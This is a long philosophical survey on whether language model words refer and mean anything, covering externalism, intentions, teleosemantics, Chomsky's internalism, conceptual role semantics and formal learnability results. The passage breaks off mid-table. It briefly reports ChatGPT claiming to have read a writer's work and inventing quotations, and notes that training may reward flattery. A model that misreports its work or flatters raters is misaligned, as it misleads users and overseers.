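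A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name for Robespierre. On a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A desire for coffee explains why someone walks to a coffee shop, as in Dennett's story of the aliens, but a desire to fall explains an apple's movements no better than gravity does. Lederman and Mahowald don't commit themselves to interpretationism, but argue that anyone who gives it some credence should count invented names as evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, the models themselves could refer to things, not just their output.

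Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that the name refers to Robespierre but deny that this requires an intention. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same story, hoping to describe the politician Paul Barras but muddling the facts. They say the story is about Robespierre anyway. This is less obvious than they suggest, because one could say that the friend was writing about Barras and got his life wrong, as Luke got Peano's wrong. They would answer that this describes what the friend meant, not what the words mean. If they are right, an invented name can refer without an intention behind it, so such a name in a model's output is weak evidence that the model has intentions.

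According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), language models add nothing to the grounding of human language and can only subtract from it, by hallucinating. The name "Marion Starlight", an example from Lederman and Mahowald, seems to be a small addition. They also stipulate that only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce meaning that is not derivative. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) disputes this and examines whether a system without mental states could use words meaningfully in its own right.

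### The missing intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a much more negative conclusion than the others, that the outputs of language models have no meaning at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words mean something on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions.
2. Large language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said is still false, which suggests that her intention settled which "bat" she used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to endless possible languages. Even within English, "boot" means footwear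 to a Canadian but can mean the storage space of a car to a Briton. Something therefore has to connect each use of a word to one set of conventions. On their view, it is enough that a concept in the speaker's mind, such as the concept of the animal, leads her to say the word, even if she doesn't consciously think about it.

The objection applies directly to "Peano". Kripke himself held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary, but only an implicit one that a child could have, and they leave open whether language models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that they can't. They say a model learns only to predict tokens, which need not be words. The same kind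 of network can process images or data about proteins, and nothing in its calculations indicates which kind of data it is handling.

Parts of this argument are weak. The signals in a human nerve carry no label for their subject either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, but this again is true only of the starting vector. Stone and Stojnić cite research from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that language models distinguish fine-grained senses of a word. However, separating the senses does not show that the words refer, because a network could sort every "bat" into two groups without either group having anything to do with animals.

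Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack the intentions in question, but argue that words can have meaning without them. In their example, a person who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. The speaker never intended to use the word "rats", yet the sentence means something false about rats and would lose a point in a quiz. Such slips happen because people choose words by an automatic process in which related words compete. Stone and Stojnić think that which word a person has said depends on the item this process selects and the history connecting it to earlier uses. Sita's sentence is false on their account too, because she selected the word for the animal, so her case supports neither side. The slip, however, is evidence that meaning doesn't require a specific intention. But the speaker who says "rats" still intends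 to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model lacks even that intention.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot doesn't need this general intention either, and they compare it with a chess program. The program does not intend to follow the rules, but its moves are moves in chess because its designers built it to make moves that the rules allow. In the same way, they argue, a chatbot's words are English words with their usual meanings.

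They add that critics of chatbots need this conclusion, because anyone who calls a chatbot's statements false is treating them as meaningful. For example, when a writer named Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her work, its replies included a claim to have read every word and quotations of lines she had not written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. That is enough to explain why Guinzburg's exchange was misleading, so the need to criticize chatbots does not decide between the two views.

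Pronouns are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they think that if nobody intended one reading, there is no fact about which is right. Stone and Stojnić reply that conventions settle what a pronoun refers to, depending on how the sentences fit together. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the two events are parallel. People find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd, even though Thatcher is the only woman mentioned. This is evidence for a convention, since the parallel leads readers to expect "her" to refer to Reagan.

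Such a convention determines what the pronoun refers to only once the relation between the clauses is fixed, and the sentence about Phil, Stanley and Liz allows both relations. When a chatbot writes a sentence like this, the surrounding text may make clear which relation holds, but sometimes nothing will. Some of the chatbot's sentences may then have no definite meaning, but this is a much weaker claim than that none of them has any.

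Stone and Stojnić, like Mandelkern and Linzen, conclude only that the output has meaning, and explicitly leave open whether the chatbot itself has asserted or meant anything. In a later book, which Stone and Stojnić discuss, Cappelen and Dever go further and claim that the model understands. They defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be in a system that works as ChatGPT does.

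### What the internal states are for

Coelho Mollo and Millière approach reference through a model's internal states. They want to know whether such a state can be about something in the world regardless of how people interpret the model's output, and they rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by what it is for. In their account a state refers if it meets two conditions:

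1. It carries information about the thing, because the thing causes it directly or indirectly.
2. It has a history of selection, such as evolution or learning, that gave it the function of carrying this information.

Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because a representation must also be capable of error. Smoke is an effect of fire and carries information about it, but smoke has no function, so it cannot misrepresent fire. By contrast, evolution kept the neurons that Hubel and Wiesel studied because they respond to edges. If one of them fires when no edge is present, it has failed at its function and so has misrepresented the scene.

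A text-only model has no direct contact with the things people write about, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can still meet the condition on information. People perceive the world and write about it, so their text carries information about it. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have told them, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model's states can be connected to things in the same indirect way.

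To meet the condition on selection, they first consider the training that follows next-word prediction. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney". People told to reward truthful answers prefer "Canberra", and training strengthens the internal states that led to it. Those states persist because they carry correct information about Australia. If the model later writes "Sydney", it has failed to perform a function that training gave it.

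This depends on what the training rewarded. Stone and Stojnić point out that the system that scores a chatbot's answers learns from the overall preferences of paid raters, who may favour an answer for many reasons, including flattery. A state that survived because it pleased raters would have the function of pleasing them, whether or not it was accurate. The argument is stronger for questions where raters check the facts, and stronger still where a program checks the answer.

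Lederman and Mahowald object that models trained without human feedback also write text that seems meaningful, so any account on which feedback makes the difference is wrong about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer this in their later post. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because these help it predict the next move. Training on prediction alone would then have selected those states for carrying information about the board. They make this argument more tentatively, and mainly for domains with formal rules.

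They also conclude that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that takes in pictures might represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a separately controlled robot doesn't gain reference just because the robot moves. Newer systems that learn to see and act together are better candidates, because training keeps some of their states for helping to produce the right result in the world.

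In a comment under the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a state with content implies a mind or understanding. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, whose designers also select its internal states because they guide successful behaviour. The most natural reply is that a thermostat does represent temperature in this minimal sense. Accepting this makes the theory easier to defend but its conclusion about language models less remarkable. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant question is how representations connect directly to things in the world, but considers it unsolved.

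On the teleosemantic view, the model's own states are about things. The externalist view does not require this. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training history could give its states "alien" contents that do not match human concepts. "Canberra" in the output would still refer to the city through the word's history of use, even if the state that produced it tracked something slightly different, such as what raters accept as a capital.

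### Degrees of grounding

The arguments so far treat reference as something a word either has or lacks. *Understanding AI* (2024) instead treats grounding as a matter of degree. It rates the functional grounding of large language models as decent, their social grounding as weak and their causal grounding as indirect. It argues that the strongest evidence of grounding is that they develop internal models of the world.

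Rhee's 2026 paper also treats reference as more than a single link between word and thing. Rhee accepts that a word can inherit its reference through text, but thinks this leaves out how a system uses the inherited reference. A person who refers to Paris can usually tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, explain how the city relates to other things, and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile, and argues that training stores such profiles across a network's parameters. People rely on this kind of performance to judge what someone else is referring to, since they can't inspect another person's thoughts. Rhee concludes that language models may have a derivative form of reference, which comes from human language and does not involve human understanding.

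Profiles and degrees are useful for describing how well a system handles a subject, but they do not fit reference very well. Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel, explain anything about Peano or correct a mistake about him, yet his "Peano" referred fully to Peano. A language model with a rich profile for Peano would do far better than Luke on all these tests, but they measure something closer to understanding than to reference.

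## Meaning without reference

The debate about whether a chatbot's "Peano" refers to Peano assumes that words refer to things and that this gives them much of their meaning. Chomsky thinks the science of language doesn't need such a relation, in people or in machines. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill also think that critics of language models have overrated reference, but they reach a much more favourable conclusion about the models than he does.

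### London and a green house

Chomsky holds that people refer to things by using words, but that the words themselves have no fixed relation to things for a science of language to describe. Philosophers call this view internalism.

His best-known example is "London". People use the word for a place, for those who live there, for buildings and institutions, and for some of the air overhead. They can do several of these at once. Somebody might complain that London is miserable, ugly and full of smog, and ought to be torn down and put up again a hundred miles off, where it would still be London. The misery belongs to the residents, the ugliness to the buildings and the smog to the air, and what survives the move is none of these. The argument from this example has roughly the following steps:

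1. If a theory of meaning paired "London" with a thing in the world, that thing would need the properties that people ascribe to London.
2. Those properties include standing on a particular site, consisting partly of buildings, and surviving the loss of both.
3. Nothing in the world has all these properties.
4. So a theory of meaning cannot pair "London" with a thing in the world.

Chomsky writes that "London is not a fiction", and Vecsey (2021), in *Chomsky's London*, corrects two critics who took his argument to imply that London is imaginary. Stainton (2006), in *Meaning and Reference*, explains Chomsky's point as one about science. London is real, but what counts as London depends on many kinds of human interests, and no natural science classifies things by those interests.

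Pietroski makes a similar point in *Semantic Internalism*. France is hexagonal, and France is a republic. If "France" simply named one object, it would follow that there is a hexagonal republic. Pietroski denies that it follows, because "hexagonal" applies to a territory and "republic" to a form of government.

The word "house" raises a related problem. Chomsky told MIT News that a dictionary only gives hints about a word, and that anybody who tries to define "house" precisely will find it "remarkably intricate". Part of the intricacy is how colour words apply to a house, which is green if its outside is green, whatever colour the rooms are. Ink is green if it dries green, even if it looks black in the bottle, and a green stoplight gives off light instead of reflecting it. If "green" stood for a set of things, the set would have to change with the noun, and working out which set applies takes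 knowledge of houses and ink as well as English.

Whole sentences have the same problem. "Poems are written by fools like me" implies that fools write all poems. "Mountains are climbed by fools like me" has the same grammar, but it doesn't imply that all mountains are climbed. Readers interpret the two differently because they know that people make poems but not mountains. Chomsky concludes that a sentence on its own has no truth conditions and gives at most what he calls "truth indications".

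### Tea, water and an externalist reply

Putnam's Twin Earth argument depends on the judgment that "water" refers to H₂O, allowing for impurities. Chomsky replies that if someone fills a cup from the tap and dips a tea bag in it, the cup contains tea. But if the water company has put tea in the reservoir as a purifier, the cup contains water, even if a chemist could not tell the two cups apart. Pietroski adds that the water from his own well is about 99.4% H₂O, while tea is 99.7% and ocean water about 96.5%. What people count as water therefore depends partly on where it came from and what it is for.

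Chomsky also objects that "reference", as Putnam uses it, is a technical term, and nobody has intuitions about technical terms. In *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, a commentary on the essay that makes this objection, the linguist Greg Kobele replies that one could ask the same question using "talking about", an ordinary phrase that people do have intuitions about, instead of "referring to". This is a good reply. Chomsky accepts that people have judgments about what somebody is talking about, but says they vary so much with the circumstances that there may be nothing general to say about them.

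The philosopher Jeffrey King gives an externalist answer to the London argument, proposing that "London" has several meanings, each standing for a different thing, such as the location or the residents. But speakers can't ordinarily use an ambiguous word in two senses at once. Pietroski points out that one can say that this book is too heavy to carry and the other was well reviewed, using "book" first for a physical object and then for its contents. But "This bear sold his stocks, and the other one protected her cubs" works only as a joke. "London" behaves like "book", so the meanings King proposes would have to be much more closely connected than the two meanings of "bear".

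If an externalist allows for that connection, the London argument is much weaker. It refutes the idea that a name stands for exactly one thing on every occasion, but an externalist could accept that a name stands for a family of related things. Stainton's version would then rest on a demanding standard for science, since he says that even a complete catalogue of the world's beetles would not count as science, because it would describe without explaining. Someone with a looser standard could study how people's words relate to cities as systematically as anyone studies beetles.

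### What Chomsky can still object to

If words don't refer even when people use them, Chomsky can't fault a language model merely because nothing links its words to objects. He allows that something like reference may hold between a term scientists invent, such as "electron", and the things it names, because scientists design their vocabulary to describe what exists regardless of human interests. But Stainton reports that on Chomsky's view such terms probably lie outside the part of the mind that handles language. On his view, then, "house", "London" and most other words don't refer to objects, whether the octopus or the castaways use them.

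The objection that remains concerns how meanings are put together. Chomsky uses "I-language" for the procedure in a speaker's mind that connects pronunciations with meanings, and Pietroski sketches how it might work. A word's meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept from a certain address in memory. The address for "book" holds at least two concepts, one of a physical copy and one of its contents. To interpret "green book", the mind would follow these steps:

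1. Fetch a concept from the "green" address.
2. Fetch a concept from the "book" address.
3. Join the two.

Only the concept of a physical copy combines with a colour, so the phrase has one natural interpretation. The sketch also explains why "France is a hexagonal republic" sounds odd but "France is hexagonal, and it is a republic" does not. In the second sentence, the listener can fetch one concept of France for "France" and another for "it".

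Two different procedures can give identical results. Pietroski compares adding 1 to a number with subtracting 1, doubling the result, adding 4 and dividing by 2. Starting from 7, the second procedure gives 6, 12, 16 and 8, and it always gives the same answer as adding 1. For Chomsky a language is the procedure itself, so a model that paired every English sentence with its correct meanings might still not have the procedure that English speakers have. It would then be a poor theory of English speakers, but it would still have some procedure for interpreting sentences. The stronger charge, that language models have no such procedure, needs evidence about the models.

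### Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, apply internalism directly to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about Peano. They first concede that the argument is valid when restricted to proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". Like Stone and Stojnić, they see that people can call a machine's statements false only if its words are about something. Otherwise, whether a sentence such as "Peano taught in Bologna" was false would depend entirely on how readers chose to interpret it.

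Baggio and Murphy deny that the argument extends to the rest of the vocabulary. "Democracy" and "love" have histories of use too, but they think those histories lead back to concepts rather than things. "Here" depends on the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. "Us" and "them" often depend on whom the speaker intends.

They then take back most of the concession. They agree that Luke's message about Peano is false, but say it is false because of how readers' own minds represent the world. A reader sees exactly the same letters in the ants' trail and in Luke's message, and the difference is that the reader suspects Luke of trying to say something. In their view, neither a language model nor its words can refer, because the model lacks what connects language to the world in people: a grammar linked to concepts, intentions to communicate, and a position in physical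 and social space.

Their solution is to separate reference from being about something. A machine's summary of physics papers is about electrons if the same text would have been about electrons had a person written it, even though the machine can't refer to electrons. This is enough to identify a text's topic, but it is less clear that it can make a sentence true or false, because "Electrons have a positive charge" and "Electrons have a negative charge" are about the same thing. Baggio and Murphy say that a machine's sentences can be true or false only relative to our own capacity for language, which comes close to the dependence on readers that they had warned against.

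Much of what they say about missing mental structures is assertion. They write that language models "patently" can't form an intention to communicate. They cite Bever and colleagues for the missing cognitive systems, but that evidence came from a few conversations with ChatGPT in 2023. Since then, o1 has described both readings of "Eliza wanted her cast out" and drawn a syntax tree for each. This is some evidence of a grammar connected to interpretations, though it has no bearing on whether a model has intentions or a place in the world.

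### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill accuse Bender and Koller of assuming, without argument, that reference is the key to meaning. They begin with expressions that people understand but that have nothing to refer to. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" though nobody has made one, and "perpetual motion machine" though nobody could. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

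Other words have referents that don't determine what they mean. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, and people once understood both without knowing that. A treaty stays in force even if somebody burns the paper it is written on. Postage stamps are usually small pieces of printed paper, but a country could make them of glass, make them larger than a house, or have people buy and track them entirely online. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents cannot determine the concept. Very roughly, in each case someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept of a stamp therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery.

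This is conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an illustration from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = ma, which says that force equals mass times acceleration. The equation does not quite define any of its three terms, and most people could say little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but they understand a good deal by knowing how the three are related. From these cases the argument about language models goes like this:

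1. The meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.
2. In a mind or a network, those relations hold among internal states.
3. Training on text can give a network internal states with many of the same relations, because people's concepts shaped the text.
4. So a network trained only on text can acquire a good part of what its words mean.

Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone discovered H₂O. Their word still had meaning, and the discovery enriched a concept they already had. On this view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others.

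They also argue that nobody can tell which meanings a system has from its design, training data or training objective, because these may reveal little about how its internal states are related. If so, the fact that a model was trained only to predict words does not show that it lacks meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists conceptual role as one of three main replies to sceptics, along with inherited reference and the proposal to settle the question by studying models' representations.

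### Whether the relations are the right ones

The second and third steps of the argument are the most open to doubt, because internal states can be related in many ways. A conceptual role consists largely of inferences, such as the one from "She bought a stamp" to "She paid for something". Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite concerns similarity instead, such as the finding that distances between a model's word vectors match people's judgments of how alike the words are. Having similar vectors for "hot" and "cold" is not enough for a system to infer that hot soup isn't cold.

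Better evidence comes from tracing what a model computes on the way to an answer. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes work from 2025 in which researchers gave a model the text "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". They found activity associated with capitals and states, then activity associated with Texas, which made "Austin" a more probable next word. One internal state led to another as one thought leads to another in an inference. But models do not always do this. Without its reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions about deeply nested sentences partly by association.

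### Whether a role fixes what a word means

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that two different things can play the same role. They start with "and", which ought to be the easiest case because its meaning seems to lie entirely in rules. One may infer "A and B" from A and B, and either part from "A and B". An electrical component called an AND-gate follows a matching pattern, with an output of 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But 1 might stand for "high voltage" or "bright", so the component does not mean "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the rules express conjunction only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false, and they deny that a language model's outputs do.

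The difficulty goes further than their example. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the gate computes "and". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The pattern of inputs and outputs therefore isn't enough to tell apart two words with very different meanings.

A defender of conceptual roles can answer that the gate's pattern is a tiny part of the role of "and". People assert what they take to be true, and infer A from "A and B" but not from "A or B". The swapped interpretation would not fit a system that did the same. In general, the more connections a concept has, the fewer other interpretations fit.

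Extra connections will not always be enough. If Putnam is right about Twin Earth, "water" can play the same role in people's thoughts on both planets and still refer to different liquids. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by rules of inference, needs some interaction with the world, such as pointing at a cat and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they allow that reference is part of the role of some concepts. But for those concepts, they must either grant that a text-only model lacks part of the meaning or rely on the externalist idea that words inherit their reference.

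### Whether two people could mean the same thing

If a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, a change anywhere in the network of words may change it. Piantadosi and Hill see this as an advantage and give the example of "postage stamp". When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to theories of this kind because any two people disagree about something. If every disagreement affects meaning, no two people mean the same thing by any word.

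The natural reply is that their meanings are similar enough. Fodor and Lepore asked how to measure similarity between two people, or two models, with different sets of relations. Two words may be close together in one vector space and far apart in another, and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. Grindrod and colleagues answer that one should compare words' neighbours and ignore their coordinates. Suppose the five words nearest to "king" in one model are "queen", "prince", "monarch", "throne" and "ruler", and four of these are also among the five nearest in another model. On this view, "king" has a similar meaning in both models, whatever numbers each uses to represent it.

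This works because both models spell their words alike, so a researcher knows to compare "queen" in one with "queen" in the other. Two languages, or two minds, do not have matching labels. In 2017, however, Guillaume Lample and colleagues aligned word vectors from different languages without knowing in advance which words corresponded, showing that the pattern of relations between words is sometimes enough to match them. On this account, sharing a meaning is a matter of degree. Internalists can hardly object, because Baggio and Murphy also think that people understand one another when their individual languages overlap enough.

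Grindrod also considers a challenge to the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Researchers have trained a second kind of network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a language model's activity into separate features, as many as 34 million in one study. If the model builds "king" out of features such as "royal" and "masculine", the word's meaning might lie in its parts rather than in its relations to other words, much as Katz and Fodor proposed in 1963. Grindrod doubts this, because the features may not be simpler parts of a meaning. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature responded to forms of "grow", which does not break the meaning into anything simpler. The autoencoder can rebuild the activity from its features, but that does not show that the features have meanings, since printed words can also be cut into meaningless strips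 and rebuilt from them.

### Learned relations or a generative procedure

Chomsky and the defenders of conceptual role agree that a word can have meaning without referring to anything, and that we should look for meaning inside the speaker or the system. They disagree about where meaning comes from. Stainton describes the Chomskian view that children build ordinary concepts from features they are born with, so a little experience is enough to trigger a word such as "house". Piantadosi and Hill think a learner can get much of a concept's role from patterns of use, and they cite language models as evidence.

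The two sides also focus on different facts. Pietroski notes that "The woman saw the boy walking towards the railway station" has three readings. The woman may have been walking there herself, she may have seen the boy who was walking there, or she may have seen him walk there. "This is the railway station that the woman saw the boy walking towards" has only the last reading. The conceptual roles of "woman", "boy" and "station" are the same in both sentences, so they can't explain why two readings disappear. A theory of conceptual roles also needs an account of how words combine, which Chomsky thinks the generative procedure provides.

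Piantadosi and Hill have the beginnings of an answer in a technique from logic called Church encoding, which represents one system by imitating its behaviour inside another. Suppose that a system has no concept of truth but can choose between two items. Define TRUE as the operation that chooses the first item and FALSE as the one that chooses the second, and define AND like this:

AND(p, q) = p(q, FALSE)

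If p is TRUE and q is FALSE, p returns the first of FALSE and FALSE, which is FALSE. If both are TRUE, p returns the first of TRUE and FALSE, which is TRUE. The other two cases also give the correct results. In 2021 Piantadosi showed how a learner using this technique could acquire trees, quantifiers and recursion, which a grammar requires, without having them at the start. He and Hill suggest that neural networks may come to represent symbols in this way during training. If they do, a learned system of relations could contain a generative procedure, and Chomsky's objection would then concern only whether people have the same procedure and whether children learn theirs or are born with it. But the 2021 result shows only that such learning is possible in principle, not that any language model has learned a grammar this way.

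## What text alone can teach about meaning, in theory

Piantadosi and Hill's argument depends on text carrying many of the relations between meanings, so that a network can learn them from text alone. Bender and Koller use their octopus thought experiment to argue that a learner can't work out what signals mean from the signals alone. Both sides argue mostly from examples. Since 2021, a few computer scientists have looked for proofs instead, which requires defining exactly what evidence a learner receives and what counts as learning a meaning.

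### Sorting expressions without knowing their values

Bender and Koller also argued that a learner could not learn what computer programs do by reading a huge collection of code without ever seeing any of it run. They acknowledged, however, that code can contain indirect evidence of its meaning. Programmers often test their work with assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value, and they write ones they expect to be true. English has rough equivalents, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

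In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could get from such evidence. They gave the learner more information than any text could provide. It can ask any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer, but it is never told what the value is. The learner "emulates" the language if it can turn expressions into representations that let a second program determine, without asking questions, whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

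Take a language made of the digits 1 to 4, alone or joined by plus signs, and a learner that has no idea what any of the symbols stands for. It lists the expressions from shortest to longest:

1, 2, 3, 4, 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 2+1, …

To represent an expression, the learner goes down the list, asks whether each entry has the same value, and uses the position of the first yes as the representation. For "3+1" the first yes comes at "4", the fourth entry, so its representation is 4. "2+2" also gets 4. For "2+3" the first yes comes at "1+4", the eighth entry, so "2+3" and "4+1" both get 8.

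Two expressions receive the same number exactly when they have the same value, and the search always ends because every expression equals itself. The numbers are only labels. Here, for example, 8 marks the expressions whose value is five. If "1" had stood for ten, "2" for twenty and so on, the learner would have received the same answers and ended up with the same labels.

The method works for every language that is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The answer to one question about two expressions therefore holds in every context. The proof also extends to other relations, including entailment, provided the learner can ask about that relation. A single label for each expression is not enough for entailment, because "dog" entails "animal" but not the reverse. The learner instead goes through a list of expressions and stores, for each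 one, its answers in both directions about every expression up to that point. For any two expressions, the record for the later one contains the answer about the earlier one. These records grow exponentially with the length of the expression, so the method is possible in theory but impractical.

### A number that no finite set of questions reveals

The same paper proves that emulation can be impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. Its example is a family of languages made of very short programs, each of which contains some number n and defines a function, "leq()", that returns True if n is less than M and False otherwise. M is the same in every program of a language, but it differs between languages and may be infinite. The learner is not told M. It has to represent "leq()" and "True" so that a separate program can determine, for any n, whether they have the same value.

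Suppose the learner asks about the programs in which n is 5, 100 and 1,000, and is told each time that "leq()" and "True" are equal. M could still be 1,001, which would make "leq()" false in the program where n is 1,001, or infinite, which would make it true there. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it builds the same representations for both languages and must be wrong about one of them. More questions don't help, because any finite series of questions has a largest n, and M could be the next number.

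English pronouns allow something similar. In "There is a number. Seven is less than it", the truth of the second sentence depends on what "it" stands for.

The result is narrower than "machines cannot learn meaning from text". Each language in the family is easy for a learner that knows M, which Merrill and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key. If n could never exceed a million, about 20 questions would be enough, since each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities. The proof does not depend on the learner being a machine, so a person who had only these answers would have the same limitation.

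The paper does not claim to prove anything about ordinary language, which differs from both settings. A reader can't question a text and has only what people happened to write. The meaning of "that" may depend on what somebody is pointing at, whereas in the proofs a value depends only on the surrounding words. Writers also disagree, and if two expressions count as equal whenever some writer would equate them, even infinitely many answers may not settle which expressions have the same meaning. Merrill and colleagues expect complications like these to make the task harder, so they expect the impossibility to carry over to ordinary language.

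Other differences weaken the case for impossibility. Emulation allows no mistakes, while people who understand English make them regularly. Merrill and colleagues accept that a looser standard might be closer to Chomsky's idea of competence. Text may also contain evidence other than assertions.

### Training networks on a logical language

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether real networks learn anything like the ideal learner's labels. They built a language out of T, F, "and", "or" and "not", in which a sentence such as ((not T) or (T and T)) has the value T or F. They trained two networks from scratch on about 819 million lines, each stating that two sentences are equal, such as (T and F) = (F or F). One network, built like GPT-2, learned by predicting the next symbol, and the other, built like RoBERTa, learned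 by filling in blanks. T and F never appeared alone on either side of a line, so no line directly gave a sentence's value.

The researchers tested the networks on new sentences. They trained a probe to tell whether two sentences had the same value, and they had the networks themselves fill in the blank in lines such as "sentence = (T and __)", where the right symbol is the sentence's value.

They then changed one rule of meaning. When "(not T)" stands beside another part of a sentence, every T in that other part now means F, and "(not F)" has the opposite effect. ((not T) or (T and T)) used to be true, but it is now false, because both of the later Ts have become F. The grammar stays the same, but T no longer has one meaning everywhere. The percentages below are for correct answers, and guessing gives 50:

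| Network and test | Fixed meanings | Meanings that depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-2 type, filling the blank | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| RoBERTa type, simple probe | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa type, filling the blank | 95.4 | 50.4 |

When meanings were fixed, both networks learned to evaluate sentences they had never seen, though the simple probe could not detect this in the RoBERTa-type network. When meanings depended on context, that network failed completely and the other failed partly. The impossibility proof does not cover this case, because there is a single language to learn and no hidden number, so the lower scores are a finding only about these two networks. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new rule also makes each sentence harder to evaluate.

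Success with fixed meanings depended on an unusual feature of the training data. For every line "a = b", the researchers also included "b = a", "a = a" and "b = b". Without the "a = a" and "b = b" lines, the probe on the GPT-2-type network did no better than guessing. Ordinary writing rarely includes statements like "corgis are corgis". Wu and colleagues did not test whether a small proportion of such lines would be enough.

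English is not strongly transparent either. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, even though both names refer to the same man. If each name had the same meaning in every context, and a sentence's meaning were built from the meanings of its parts, the two sentences would mean the same thing.

Wu and colleagues looked for this distinction in GPT-2 and BERT, another early model. They used pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", which are not equivalent because she may not know who was first. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent. Probes got every simple pair right, but they could do so by spotting verbs like "wants". When each sentence joined a clause of each kind, so that spotting the verbs no longer helped, accuracy fell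 to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT.

Those two models did poorly, but the result is weak evidence about current ones, since BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. A probe may also find nothing because it is too simple, as the first row for the RoBERTa-type network in the table shows.

### What writers leave out

Somebody who has just written "I have two cats" is much more likely to continue with "One is orange" than with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it. So the sentences that people avoid putting together may be evidence of which sentences follow from others, even where nobody has stated whether two expressions are equal.

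Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a theory from 2022 that makes this exact. The theory assumes "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Having said x, such a speaker says y with a probability that rises with the information y would add and falls with the effort of saying it:

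P(y | x, speaker's beliefs) ∝ exp(information y adds − cost of y)

From this follows a score for any two sentences, which uses only the probabilities of texts:

score(x, y) = log [ P(x then y) / P(x then END) ] − log [ P(y then y) / P(y then END) ]

The first part of the score measures how likely y is to follow x, compared with the text stopping after x. The second part measures how likely y is to follow itself, compared with the text stopping after y. Repeating y is fully redundant, and if x entails y, then y is just as redundant after x, so the score is zero.

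With invented probabilities for what comes next, the test works like this:

| Text so far | "I have a cat" comes next | "I have two cats" comes next | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
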